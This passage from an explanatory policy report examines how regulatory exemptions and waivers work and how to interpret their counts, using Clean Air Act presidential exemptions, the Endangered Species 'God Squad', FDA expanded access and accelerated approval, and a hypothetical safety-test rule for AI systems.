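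Apart from presidential exemptions, the Clean Air Act lets the EPA or a state give an existing plant up to one more year if it needs the time to install controls. Formosa Plastics told the EPA that it needed longer to design and install equipment at its Baton Rouge plant, and it asked for a two-year presidential exemption that would also cover monitoring, record-keeping and reporting. An engineer could have checked whether the plant needed more time, but even if it did, that was no obvious reason to stop keeping records.

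### Whether a court can check the determinations

Community and environmental groups have brought five lawsuits in the federal district court in Washington. The U.S. Department of Justice argues mainly that the court has no power to hear them. It says the Clean Air Act lists the decisions that judges may review, and the decision to grant an exemption is not on the list. It also argues that a court cannot order the President to reverse a discretionary decision, and that an order against the EPA would achieve nothing because the exemptions take effect without EPA action. The department thinks the duty to report to Congress suggests that Congress itself meant to supervise the use of this power. It adds that the exemptions last two years at most and take away nobody's rights.

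The department says that if the court does hear the cases, it may ask only whether the President made the two determinations, not whether they were correct. The plaintiffs are relying on an old form of action against officials who exceed their legal powers, which the Supreme Court described in 2025 as "essentially a Hail Mary pass". They reply that the conditions would not limit the President at all if he only had to recite them.

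The government's argument is stronger on national security than on whether the technology is available. Judges have good reason to defer to a president on national security, since they lack the information and the responsibility. Whether a coke plant can buy a working control system is an ordinary technical question. The EPA answers such questions whenever it writes a standard, and courts routinely review the answers. But Congress assigned both determinations to the president in the same sentence, which allows the government to claim that the technical finding deserves the deference courts usually give on national security.

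The rulings so far have concerned timing and procedure. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Air Alliance Houston v. Trump*, Judge Paul Friedman paused the coal-plant case in September 2025 because the EPA was reconsidering the underlying rule, and he refused to restart it in November. The EPA completed its repeal of the stricter limits in February 2026, which in effect made the coal exemptions permanent, and the court paused the case again in March. That month, another judge combined the other four cases to settle whether a court may hear them at all. Those cases passed to Friedman in April, and the parties filed their last scheduled briefs on 22 May 2026. French and Coombe's docket, which runs to mid-November, lists no relief granted.

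### How costly an exception should be

A company could request one of these exemptions by sending an email, whereas a Clean Water Act variance requires an engineering study and a legal argument. Political scientists have examined how hard it should be to get an exception, though in trade treaties. Many of these treaties contain an escape clause, which lets a government suspend a promise to keep tariffs low if a surge of imports threatens a domestic industry. Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner modelled these clauses in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001).

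In their model, two governments deal with each other year after year. Both do better in the long run with low tariffs, but now and then, unpredictably, one comes under strong pressure at home to protect an industry. Without an escape clause, a government under enough pressure breaks the treaty, the other retaliates, and cooperation collapses. An escape clause lets the government under pressure accept a penalty, raise its tariffs for a while and then return to the treaty without retaliation.

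In a simplified model, let *b* be what the government gains this year from protecting the industry, *k* what it loses by using the clause, and *v* what it loses by breaking the treaty outright. If *k* is lower than *v*, the government keeps its promise when *b* is below *k* and uses the clause when *b* is above it. If *k* is close to zero, the government uses the clause under the slightest pressure, and the treaty restrains nobody. If *k* is higher than *v*, the government loses less by breaking the treaty, so it doesn't use the clause, and a severe shock destroys the agreement. The clause therefore works only if using it hurts the government, but less than breaking the treaty would.

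The email exemptions look like the case where *k* is close to zero, and companies did respond in large numbers. But this only weakly confirms the theory, because the administration wanted to relax the rules anyway and might have granted as many exemptions even if it had required a longer form. The model also omits an important difference between trade and pollution. A trading partner can retaliate or demand compensation, which gives a government that wants to escape a trade rule a reason to hold back. People who live beside a chemical plant can do neither, so the law has to provide that reason.

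A flat fee would be a poor way to discourage unjustified applications, since a rich company could pay it however weak its case. Requiring proof works better, because a company can usually prove a real difference more easily than it can make a convincing case for an imaginary one. Requiring compensating measures can also help. If a plant had to monitor its emissions more closely while it was exempt, a company that only wanted to save money would have less reason to apply.

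### Dependence on officials, and the safety valve

Demanding more proof favours applicants who can afford lawyers and engineers. The legal scholar Richard Epstein makes this point as part of a broader attack on waivers. His *Government by Waiver* (2011) argued that the power to excuse people from rules is more insidious than the power to impose them. People notice coercion and resist it, but a company that needs a waiver has a reason to stay on good terms with the officials who grant it, and it becomes a poor critic of the government.

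Epstein's main example was the 2010 health-care law. By early March 2011 the health department had granted 1,040 one-year waivers to organisations that offered very basic insurance plans, including PepsiCo, Foot Locker and many union branches. Epstein asked what would happen to employers without the resources or political connections to apply, and what officials might demand when the waivers came up for renewal. He also described local governments that waive a planning requirement if the developer pays for a school or a park. He thought courts offered little protection because almost any case is distinctive enough for an agency to justify treating it differently, lawsuits take too long, and a drug company with several applications before the FDA will hesitate to sue over one of them.

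Epstein accepts that a large society will always produce hard cases that call for exceptions. He would prefer far less regulation, so that fewer such cases arise, but he concedes that this will not happen soon. That leaves the question of how to run waivers in the meantime.

The usual defence of waivers comes from *WAIT Radio v. FCC* (1969), in which the D.C. Circuit warned that a rule with no allowance for hardship is more likely to be undercut. WAIT was a Chicago radio station licensed to broadcast only in the daytime. At night the FCC kept certain frequencies clear so that distant listeners could receive a few powerful stations. WAIT proposed to broadcast at night through a directional antenna, which it said would protect those listeners' reception, and the FCC refused with little explanation.

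Judge Leventhal's opinion linked the FCC's freedom to govern by general rules to having a "safety valve" for special circumstances. An agency that can hear exceptional cases may apply its rule firmly to all the others, without reopening the policy each time. An applicant still "faces a high hurdle even at the starting gate" and must set out specific facts that show why a waiver would serve the public interest without undermining the rule. In return, the agency must consider a serious application properly and give reasons for its decision. The court sent the case back because the FCC had not done this. The FCC refused the waiver again with a fuller explanation, and the court upheld the refusal in 1972.

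*WAIT Radio* explains how an agency can grant waivers and still govern by general rules, but it only partly answers Epstein's charge of dependence. Giving reasons helps because it commits the agency to treating the next similar case the same way. Epstein starts from the same principle, that a government, like a monopoly, owes equal treatment to like cases. The Clean Water Act variance comes fairly close to meeting it. Any mill without room for ponds can make the same argument, and a company's political connections have no bearing on whether its land is flat. Officials also have little room to bargain, because a looser limit must match the plant's difference. Epstein approves of conditions related to the matter in hand, such as a larger filter, and objects to unrelated ones, such as a donation to a wilderness fund.

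Epstein's charge fits the presidential exemptions much better. The proclamations give nearly identical reasons for very different industries, so a company cannot tell from them what it would have to prove. A company that obeyed the rule early and paid for its controls is worse off than a competitor that waited and wrote to the White House. NRDC and its allies would not share Epstein's wish for less regulation, but they make a similar complaint about unexplained favours.

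In April 2026 Senators Sheldon Whitehouse and Adam Schiff introduced a bill that would require the consent of Congress before a president could grant such an exemption. That would open each exemption to public argument, but it could also make exemptions too hard to get. Congress took 38 years to free pesticide residues from the Delaney Clause, and a plant with a real emergency could not wait for a vote. A less drastic change would divide the decision. The EPA's engineers would first have to find in writing, for each plant, that the technology was unavailable. The President could then decide whether national security justified an exemption. Courts could review the engineers' finding in the usual way and leave the President's judgment alone. The same division would strengthen the federal AI waiver, which an agency's own chief AI officer can grant. Someone outside the agency could check whether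 a test would raise the overall risk, and the agency's leaders would still judge how much a delay would harm its work.

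## What do waiver counts reveal, at zero and at nearly 100 percent?

Section 112(i)(4) of the Clean Air Act went unused for decades before President Trump exempted about 200 facilities under it, so the years without exemptions did not predict its later use. A high approval rate can also mislead. The FDA allows about 99 percent of the requests it receives to treat patients with unapproved drugs, but its review may still matter because doctors and drug companies turn down some requests before the FDA sees them. Interpreting either number requires knowing who might have asked for an exception and what they did instead.

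### Four explanations of zero waivers

Suppose a regulator requires a safety test for each of 100 AI systems and reports a year later that it has granted no waivers.

The rule may fit these systems, and their owners may obey it. If so, an inspector should find a test report for every system, dated before anyone used it. Owners would also have spent money on tests, and a few would have redesigned or abandoned systems that were likely to fail.

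But owners or officials may have reclassified the difficult systems as outside the rule. The rule would then cover fewer systems than an outsider would expect. Some excluded systems would closely resemble covered ones, and the written reasons for excluding them would repeat the same few phrases.

Owners may also break the rule without applying for a waiver. Applying means telling the regulator that a system does not comply, so an owner who expects no inspection has good reason not to apply. If owners are doing this, inspectors, accidents or whistleblowers would reveal covered systems with no test report, and penalties would be rare.

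Or the power to grant waivers may be dormant. The law allows them, but no office accepts applications, nobody knows what an applicant would have to prove, or everyone expects a refusal. Owners with a real hardship would then complain, lobby against the rule, or shut down systems that are worth running. If an official later made it easy to apply, applications would arrive in a rush, as they did under section 112(i)(4).

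These explanations can overlap. An agency that has never used its waiver power might have tested its simple systems, reclassified the hard ones and neglected the rest.

### A model of one hundred systems

In a hypothetical example, 100 owners each have one system. Complying costs the first owner 1 unit, the second 2 units, and so on up to 100. A waiver costs 60 units, counting fees, engineers' time and delay. Each owner takes the cheapest route available, and complies if two routes cost the same. If owners can only comply or seek a waiver, the 60 whose compliance costs are 60 units or less comply, and the other 40 seek waivers.

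Now suppose that an owner can also get a system reclassified for 30, perhaps by hiring a consultant to argue that its output is not the principal basis for any decision. The 30 owners with the lowest costs comply, the other 70 reclassify, and nobody seeks a waiver. The waiver count has fallen from 40 to zero, although the waiver procedure has not changed. Of the 70 who reclassified, 40 would otherwise have sought waivers and 30 would have complied. The number of systems that meet the requirement has therefore fallen from 60 to 30, but an outsider who sees only the waiver count might think that compliance had improved.

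Changing the costs produces zero waivers in other ways:

| Routes open to owners | Comply | Seek a waiver | Reclassify | Break the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply, or waiver at 60 | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, plus reclassification at 30 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 0 |
| The same, plus breaking the rule at an expected penalty of 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Comply only, because the waiver power is dormant | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
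| Comply, or waiver by email at 1 | 1 | 99 | 0 | 0 |

A count of zero waivers is therefore consistent with 100, 30 or 20 compliant systems. The last two rows have the same systems and the same rule, and differ only in how hard a waiver is to get. The count is zero when getting one is prohibitively hard and 99 when it is trivial.

Waiver counts above zero can mislead for the same reason. Suppose that only the owners with even-numbered costs have systems close enough to the definition to plausibly reclassify them. Of those 50 owners, 15 comply and 35 reclassify. Of the other 50, 30 comply and 20 seek waivers. The regulator sees waivers fall from 40 to 20 and may consider this a success, although the rule no longer covers 35 of the systems.

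The model doesn't account for officials who can refuse a reclassification, or for some owners who would comply even at a high cost because they care about safety or their reputation. It also treats every reclassification as a way to save money, but some are correct. A tool that has no influence on decisions doesn't belong under a rule about decisions. Somebody therefore has to check whether the systems that left the rule should have left, as well as count them.

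### How much a zero can rule out

Even an accurate count of zero waivers leaves some doubt about how often they would occur over a longer period. Hanley and Lippman-Hand's *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983) explained to doctors a quick way to measure that doubt, called the rule of three. If each of *n* cases independently has the same chance *p* of leading to a waiver, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that would still produce a zero at least 5 percent of the time is very close to 3/*n* once *n* reaches about 30, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With no waivers in 100 cases, the 95 percent upper bound on the waiver rate is therefore about 3 percent.

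The *n* in this formula has to be the number of systems the rule still covers. In the second row of the table, that is 30, so the bound is about 10 percent. Using all 100 systems would give 3 percent, less than a third of the correct bound. Neither figure applies to the 70 systems that left, which had the highest compliance costs and were the most likely to need waivers.

The assumption that cases are independent also matters. If one official decides every case and has privately resolved to refuse them all, a hundred cases without a waiver provide little more evidence than a single case would. A new official could change the rate immediately.

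### The snail darter and the exemption committee

The Endangered Species Act of 1973 has some of the longest runs of low waiver counts in American regulation. Section 7 requires federal agencies to ensure that nothing they do, fund or permit is likely to jeopardise a protected species or damage its critical habitat. Congress originally included no procedure for exceptions to this section.

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company, was building the Tellico Dam when a zoologist discovered the snail darter, a three-inch fish, in the stretch of river the dam would flood. The government listed the fish as endangered in 1975. In *TVA v. Hill* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that TVA could not complete the dam, although Congress had already spent more than $100 million on it. Chief Justice Burger wrote that Congress had meant to halt the trend towards extinction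 "whatever the cost".

Congress responded within months by creating the Endangered Species Committee, nicknamed the "God Squad" because it can allow a species to die out. Its members are six senior federal officials and one representative from each affected state. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee (“God Squad”) Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026), the committee must ordinarily find that the project has no reasonable and prudent alternative, that its benefits outweigh those of other courses of action, that it is of regional or national significance, and that the applicant followed the procedure in good faith. The committee must also require measures to reduce the harm. Although the Act's term is "exemption", the result works like a waiver with compensating measures.

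At its first meeting, in January 1979, the committee granted an exemption to the Grayrocks Dam in Wyoming, which threatened whooping crane habitat downstream. It unanimously refused one to Tellico because the benefits of finishing the dam would not cover even the remaining costs. Later that year Congress exempted Tellico anyway, in a spending bill, and TVA closed the gates. A count of only the committee's decisions would therefore include Tellico as a refusal, even though the dam got its exemption.

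In 1992 the committee exempted 13 of 44 proposed timber sales in Oregon forests where the northern spotted owl lived. The government later withdrew the exemption request (Brown, 2026, *Panel last convened during Timber Wars exempts Gulf oil drilling*). The committee granted no more exemptions for 34 years.

### Why projects did not reach the committee

A project reaches the committee only after several earlier decisions. The agency behind it decides whether the project could affect a protected species. If it concludes that there will be no effect, it goes ahead without consulting anyone. Otherwise it consults the Fish and Wildlife Service (FWS), which deals mainly with land and freshwater species, or the National Marine Fisheries Service (NMFS). Most consultations stay informal and end when the service agrees that harm is unlikely. In a formal consultation, the service's biologists give an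 opinion on whether the project would jeopardise a species. If it would, they look for an alternative, which under the regulations must be economically and technically feasible. The agency needs an exemption only if the biologists find no alternative or if it rejects the one they offer.

*Data contradict common perceptions about a controversial provision* (Malcom and Li, 2015) analysed all 88,290 consultations that the FWS recorded from 2008 to April 2015. Only 6,829 were formal, according to Endangered Species Law and Policy's *Widely Divergent Views of Section 7 Consultation Described in PNAS Articles*. Two ended in a finding of jeopardy, and neither finding stopped a project. In one case, the FWS withdrew its objection after the Forest Service revised its plan to use fire retardant on national forests. In the other, a Californian water project that threatened the delta smelt, a small fish,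 could proceed with changes.

The committee's zero exemptions should be compared with the number of cases in which an agency could have applied for one. In the FWS records, only two agencies could have applied. NMFS made 72 jeopardy findings between 2000 and mid-2017, which brings the total to 74. By the rule of three, zero applications in 74 cases puts the upper bound on the application rate at about 4 percent. Using all 88,290 FWS consultations would wrongly put it at about one in 29,000, because nearly all of those projects had no use for an exemption.

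The shortage of jeopardy findings is harder to explain than the shortage of exemptions. Li, then at the conservation group Defenders of Wildlife, gave two explanations to a House subcommittee in *Testimony of Ya-Wei Li* (2017). Agencies may have learned to design less harmful projects and to discuss them with the FWS early. The Army Corps of Engineers, for example, drew up a conservation plan for three species on the lower Mississippi in 2013. Five months later it committed to the plan during a consultation on its flood control and navigation work, and the FWS found no jeopardy. If most consultations went like that, the low count would be a sign of success.

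Li doubted that they all did. Some of the projects were highly controversial, and their sponsors cared mainly about getting them built. Li worried that the FWS, short of money and under political pressure, might be approving projects it should have changed further. Li's concern carries some weight because Li was there to defend the Act against the charge that it obstructs development, and the low count was the best evidence for that defence.

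Earlier figures strengthen this doubt. A study that Li cites covered 73,560 FWS consultations from 1987 to 1991, about 2,000 of them formal, and reported 350 jeopardy findings. Two consultations accounted for 63 percent of those findings, leaving about 130 from the rest. Two decades later, the FWS made only two jeopardy findings in more than three times as many formal consultations. Better project design and a habit of opening formal consultations for milder cases could each explain part of the fall, but it would be surprising if they explained all of it.

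The way the services measure harm can also hide the combined effect of many projects. Biologists ask whether a project would appreciably reduce a whole species' chances of survival and recovery, and a single dock or sea wall almost never would. A hundred docks might, but biologists can detect this only by adding up the harm. Evansen, Li and Malcom (2020), in *Same law, diverging practice*, read 123 consultations on sea turtles in Florida and found only three that took account of the harm the services had already authorised. Most of the biologists they spoke to kept a running total, in anything from a spreadsheet to notes on a whiteboard, but the totals rarely made it into the analysis.

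The evidence is better on whether agencies misjudge their own projects. *Novel data show expert wildlife agencies are important to endangered species protection* (Evans, Malcom and Li, 2019) compares agencies' expectations with NMFS biologists' conclusions. The two agreed 79 percent of the time. The paper reports that agencies had underestimated the harm in 71 percent of disagreements. That is hard to reconcile with its breakdown of individual species determinations, in which agencies rated the harm too high about 11,100 times and too low about 3,500 times. The evidence on serious errors is clearer. In 22 consultations, an agency had concluded that its project would not harm a species, but NMFS found that the project would jeopardise the species' existence. Those errors account for 219 determinations, about a third of all NMFS's jeopardy determinations.

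Both explanations of the low count are therefore probably true. Negotiation and redesign explain why agencies did not need the committee, but the missing totals suggest that the FWS did not catch all the harm.

### The Gulf of Mexico exemption

The committee's long inactivity ended on 31 March 2026, when it exempted oil and gas activities in the Gulf of Mexico. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had notified the Interior Secretary that national security required the exemption. Under section 7(j) of the Act, which nobody had used before, the committee "shall" grant an exemption if the Defense Secretary makes that finding. Stevenson and DiGiacomo-Rapp (2026) reported in *Trump Cabinet exempts Gulf drilling from species protections* that all six members voted in favour and said they had no discretion to do otherwise.

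The Act was not blocking oil production at the time. In 2025 NMFS found that drilling could jeopardise Rice's whale, which lives only in the Gulf and numbers about 51, but it also specified precautions that let the industry continue. Earthjustice's *‘Extinction Committee’ Allows Oil Drillers to Ignore Species Protections* points out that the government had denied no permits under the Act. Hegseth conceded that production did not face a halt. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Endangered Species Committee Exempts Oil and Gas Activities in the Gulf*, he argued that environmental groups might persuade a court to strike down the NMFS opinion, and that the country should not wait to find out. A court had struck down the previous opinion in 2024, although NMFS replaced it in time to avoid a gap. The United States was also at war with Iran, and petrol prices were rising.

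The exemption is the committee's third in 47 years. The earlier two concerned a dam and 13 timber sales, while this one covers existing Gulf leases and any that the government issues through 2029. A lease can last 40 years. Counting each exemption equally would leave out the most important facts about this one, which are how much it covers and how long the leases can last.

The committee also decided that the usual application requirements and standards do not apply to national security exemptions. Its order requires operators to keep taking the precautions already built into the programme, such as measures to avoid hitting whales, but the Harvard programme found it unclear how anyone could enforce them under the Act. Beveridge & Diamond's *Endangered Species Act ‘God Squad’ Exempts Offshore Oil and Gas Operations*, a law firm's advice to the industry, suggests that operators may be able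 to seek changes to species conditions in their existing permits, but may want to wait for the courts.

Opponents brought at least eight challenges, according to Bloomberg Law's *‘God Squad’ Species Case Filed in the Wrong Court, DOJ Argues*: three in the federal district court in Washington, four in the Fifth Circuit and one in the Eleventh. Much of the argument so far has been about which court should hear them. The U.S. government argues in *Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff’s Amended Complaint* (2026) that the Act requires every challenge to an exemption to go to the appeals courts. NRDC (2026) had already argued in its amended complaint that this applies only to decisions the committee reaches through its ordinary procedure, which the committee had skipped. The district court sided with the government three times in November 2026. *Judge Dismisses Gulf Wildlife Exemption Suit,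 Citing Appeals-Court Jurisdiction* (Mike-DefendAnimals, 2026) explained that the last ruling, on 23 November, did not address whether the exemption is lawful. The consolidated cases in the Fifth Circuit continue.

Environmental groups sued in Maryland over the 2025 NMFS opinion, arguing that it repeated the previous opinion's errors. A judge dismissed the case as moot on 24 June 2026 because of the exemption, according to *Court dismisses lawsuit over Gulf oil and gas analysis after ‘God Squad’* (Farah, 2026). The exemption therefore removed both the duty to prevent the harm and an opportunity to test the government's estimate of it.

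Until 2026, there were no national security exemptions and few ordinary ones, for different reasons. Agencies rarely needed the ordinary exemption, which was slow and demanding, because they could negotiate. The national security power was dormant, although it had always been easy to use because it requires only one official's finding, which the committee treats as binding.

### When the FDA allows nearly every request

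Expanded access, which lets seriously ill patients take unapproved drugs outside trials, is at the other extreme. It is the modern form of the 1987 "treatment use" rule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2017 that the FDA had allowed 99 percent of the nearly 5,800 requests it received in fiscal years 2012 to 2015.

The FDA may rarely refuse requests because others screen them first, though a reviewer who hardly ever refuses may also not be reviewing anything. Before the FDA receives a request, the patient's doctor must judge that the drug is no more dangerous than the disease, and the manufacturer must agree to supply it. The manufacturer can refuse for any reason, including a shortage of the drug or a fear that patients will leave its trials. Some manufacturers told the auditors they worried that the FDA would hold a bad outcome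 in a very sick patient against the drug when deciding whether to approve it. The auditors recommended that the FDA explain more clearly how it uses such information.

Suppose 200 patients ask their doctors for an unapproved drug. The doctors turn down 60 and the manufacturers another 40, so the FDA receives 100 requests and allows 99. Its approval rate is 99 percent, yet just under half of the patients get the drug. These figures are invented. Nobody has the real ones, because manufacturers do not have to report their refusals to the FDA. In 2014 the company Chimerix refused an experimental antiviral drug to Josh Hardy, a seven-year-old with a dangerous infection. After a public campaign, it set up a small trial with the FDA's help and treated him. If the family had given up after the first refusal, the FDA's statistics would not have included his case.

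The approval rate also doesn't show the changes that the FDA makes to requests it allows. Scott Gottlieb, then its commissioner, told Congress in 2017 that the agency made meaningful changes to protect the patient in about a tenth of cases, such as adjusting the dose. A review process with a high approval rate can still be useful, so an auditor should count the conditions placed on approvals as well as the refusals.

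The federal Right to Try Act of 2018 came close to testing whether the FDA or manufacturers did more to limit access to experimental drugs. It lets some patients with life-threatening diseases take a drug that has completed the first phase of trials, without permission from the FDA or an ethics board, but the manufacturer must still agree. If the FDA had been the main obstacle, many patients should have used the new route. Instead, manufacturers have reported supplying only a handful of drugs a year under the Act, whereas the FDA was receiving more than 1,400 expanded access requests a year before the Act passed. This suggests that manufacturers' decisions were the tighter constraint. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the reports count drugs, not patients, and a manufacturer might prefer expanded access for the protection that outside review offers.

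Companies that emailed the government for air pollution exemptions also seem to have received them nearly every time, although the EPA's engineers had not checked their claims. An approval rate near 100 percent can therefore come from a procedure that receives requests others have already examined or from one that examines nothing.

### Telling the explanations apart

The most direct test is to re-examine a random sample of the cases classified as outside the rule. The reviewers should not know the original answer or work for the office that gave it. They should also review some cases classified as inside the rule, so that they can find errors in both directions. A small sample is enough to detect a large problem. If half of the 70 reclassified systems in the model belonged under the rule, a random sample of ten would miss all of them less than one time in a thousand. Showing that errors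 are rare takes a larger sample. By the rule of three, reviewers would have to find no mistakes in about 300 cases to put the error rate below 1 percent.

The consultation records contain something close to such an audit. Agencies can proceed without consulting when they expect no effect on a species, but thousands of these judgments reached NMFS anyway. Evans and colleagues report that NMFS biologists disagreed with 1,071 of 4,742 "no effect" determinations, more than a fifth, and found jeopardy in 55. The cases were not a random sample, so the rate among those NMFS never saw could be higher or lower, but these results are still a good reason to check the unseen cases.

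When a rule takes effect at a set number, auditors can check whether cases cluster just below it. French companies took on extra legal duties at 50 employees, and economists found that unusually many reported 49. Some may really have stopped hiring, but Askenazy, Breda and colleagues argued in 2022, after comparing different official records, that many had under-reported their workforce. Auditors cannot tell a real change from a false report by clustering alone, so they need a second measurement that the company does not control. When a rule depends on wording, as OMB's "principal basis" test for high-impact AI does, auditors can instead search the files for stock phrases and ask the officials who use a system whether they ever overrule it.

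The dates of reclassifications are also useful. If an agency reclassifies systems because they have changed, its decisions should follow those changes and be spread over the year. A burst of decisions in the weeks before a compliance deadline, all removing systems from the rule, suggests that the deadline was the reason. But agencies also tend to catch up on overdue paperwork before deadlines, so auditors should check whether the system or its use changed and whether any decisions brought systems under the rule. They could run this check on federal AI inventories around the April 2026 deadline. They also need to know whether the definition changed. On 30 March 2026, the day before the Gulf exemption, a federal court struck down four provisions of the consultation rules and revived the pre-2019 versions, according to the law firm Bracewell (2026). Counts from before and after that ruling may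 not be comparable.

Finally, auditors can compare bodies that apply the same rule to similar cases. NMFS found jeopardy in 1.5 percent of its formal consultations and the FWS in 0.03 percent, a fiftyfold difference under one statute. The two services deal with different species and projects, which could account for much of the gap. Evansen and colleagues therefore chose the most similar consultations they could, all on Army Corps projects in Florida that might affect sea turtles, and scored each file on how fully it covered what a consultation should contain. NMFS files were 1.4 times as likely to score higher. NMFS explained in every informal file why the consultation had stayed informal, while some FWS approvals were just a sticker on the agency's request, with no reasons given.

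The scorers knew which service had written each file, and a thorough file can still reach the wrong conclusion. The FWS had about 15 times as many species to look after on a similar budget, so haste is a more likely explanation than bad faith. Nobody can tell from an approval sticker whether the project was harmless, so those approvals would be a sensible place to start a random audit.

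## Do expiry dates end exceptions?

Officials usually grant an exception as temporary relief, but whether it ends depends largely on what happens if nobody acts. A sunset ends the exception on a set date unless someone extends it. An open-ended exception continues until an official revokes it. An evidence deadline also sets a date, so it is easy to mistake for a sunset, but it only requires the holder to supply proof by then. If the proof is late, the exception continues.

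| Design | If nobody acts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset | The exception ends | Two-year presidential exemptions from air pollution limits |
| Open-ended | The exception continues | Emergency authorisation of a COVID-19 test |
| Evidence deadline | The exception continues and the proof is overdue | Accelerated approval of a drug |

The rule may not return even when an exception has an expiry date. Coal plants had two-year exemptions from the stricter limits, but the EPA repealed those limits before the exemptions came up for renewal. Officials can also postpone the expiry date. In 2020 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department, protected makers of COVID-19 vaccines and treatments from most lawsuits for a limited time. HHS's *12th Amendment to Declaration Under the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act* (2024) extended that protection to the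 end of 2029.

### Approval on a surrogate measure

Accelerated approval, which the FDA created in response to AIDS, is a well-documented example of an evidence deadline. A company can sell a drug based on a surrogate measure, such as shrinking tumours, while it runs a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients live longer or feel better. If they do, the drug gets regular approval. This works like a variance, because the FDA accepts a different kind of proof and requires the later trial as a compensating measure.

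The FDA and the company agree on a completion date for the trial, but the approval does not lapse if the company misses it. The U.S. Code's *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions* allows but does not require the FDA to withdraw the drug if the company does not pursue the trial diligently or if the trial fails.

*Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a 2022 report by the department's inspector general (HHS OIG), covered all 278 accelerated approvals that the FDA's drug centre granted from 1992 to 2021. Of these, 104 (37 percent) still had unfinished trials, and 35 of those 104 (13 percent of all approvals) had at least one trial past its original completion date. The 35 were about 20 months late on average, according to Medical Economics, and four were between five and nearly twelve years late.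 Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes, spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on the 18 drugs with late trials.

Neither percentage measures how often companies miss their deadlines. BioPharma Dive, a trade news site, noted that 70 of the 278 approvals dated from 2020 and 2021, so many of the unfinished trials were not yet due. Counting unfinished trials also leaves out those that finished late. Deshmukh and colleagues came closer to measuring missed deadlines in 2023 by following approvals from 2012 to 2021. They found that companies had failed to complete more than half of the confirmatory studies in the agreed time, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals.

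### Makena's twelve years on the market

In 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, an injection for women who were pregnant with one baby and had previously given birth too early. An initial trial had found fewer births before 37 weeks, which the FDA thought reasonably likely to predict healthier babies. The confirmatory trial finished in 2019, 64 months late, and found no benefit.

The FDA proposed to withdraw Makena in 2020. The manufacturer asked for a hearing, which The Hospitalist reported did not take place until October 2022. In April 2023, two and a half years after the proposal, the FDA's commissioner and chief scientist ended the approval of Makena and its generic copies with immediate effect (Craven, 2023, *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena*).

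Makena's trial was 64 months late in 2019, so it should have finished in about 2014. The drug's twelve years on the market therefore consist of roughly three that the FDA had allowed for the trial, five of delay, and four between the result and the withdrawal. Finishing the trial on time would have eliminated only the five years of delay. The drug stayed on sale for the last four years, despite the evidence, because ending an approval took so long.

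### What the 2022 law changed

Congress tightened the system in December 2022, mainly because of Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug. In 2021 the FDA had granted the drug accelerated approval because it cleared a protein from the brain. The FDA's expert advisers had opposed approval, and three of them resigned. The Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act lets the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug. Companies must report progress about every 180 days instead of once a year. If the FDA decides no confirmatory study is needed, it must publish the reason.

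The act also created a quicker way to withdraw a drug. The company gets notice, an explanation, a meeting with the commissioner or a delegate, and a written appeal. The FDA must take public comments and, if the company asks, consult an advisory committee that has not yet considered the matter. The procedure does not include the kind of hearing Makena's manufacturer obtained. Makena's case stayed under the old rules because the act did not affect withdrawals the FDA had already proposed, according to Counsel Stack's *21 U.S.C. § 356–2*.

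Accelerated approval still sets a deadline for evidence. In a radio report on KMUW (2023), an expert described the new powers as "discretionary rather than mandatory", so an official has to decide to use them.

### Whether the delays have shortened

Overdue trials are now typically much less late than they were, but their number has not clearly fallen. For *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty*, Dardouri and DiStefano searched the FDA's database in January 2026 for confirmatory requirements past their original due dates.

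| Date of count | Overdue | How late |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021, Deshmukh and colleagues, as HCPLive reported | 24 requirements | Median 1.8 years |
| May 2022, HHS OIG | 35 approvals | Average about 20 months |
| January 2026, Dardouri and DiStefano | 24 requirements | Median 4.6 months |

The three groups counted differently, so their figures can be compared only roughly. Seven of the 24 requirements in the latest count were more than a year late, and one was nearly five years late. The median could also have fallen because the FDA withdrew drugs, which removed old cases, even if companies ran their trials no faster.

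*Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) reports that the FDA withdrew six accelerated approvals for cancer between 1999 and 2021, and 25 since 2021. It also cites an analysis in which the average time from accelerated to regular approval for cancer drugs fell from 4.3 years in 1992–2013 to 2.3 years in 2014–2024, while the average time to withdrawal fell from 9.5 years to 3.2. These averages may overstate the speedup. If the analysis grouped drugs by the date of accelerated approval, a drug approved in 2022 could be included only if it received regular approval or was withdrawn within about two years, so the later averages would leave out slower cases that are still unresolved.

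The 2022 act did not cause all of the change, because cases were already moving faster before it passed. There is better evidence for its requirement for early trials. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) examined 102 uses of cancer drugs that went from accelerated to regular approval. The median wait was 2.8 years when the confirmatory trial was already under way at the time of accelerated approval, and 5.6 years when it was not. Companies may start trials early for the drugs they have most faith in, so the early start may not explain the whole gap. But starting early clearly helps, because the company can enrol patients before the drug goes on sale.

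Contested withdrawals offer less evidence, since manufacturers have fought only three. Avastin's breast cancer use took 11 months to withdraw and Makena took 30, both under the old procedure. Pepaxto, a blood cancer drug, took seven months under the new one. In most other cases the company agreed to withdraw when the FDA asked. In 2020 the FDA granted accelerated approval to one use of the lung cancer drug Zepzelca. It withdrew approval for that use on 30 September 2026, after the confirmatory trial failed to show longer survival (Attobrah, 2026, *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*).

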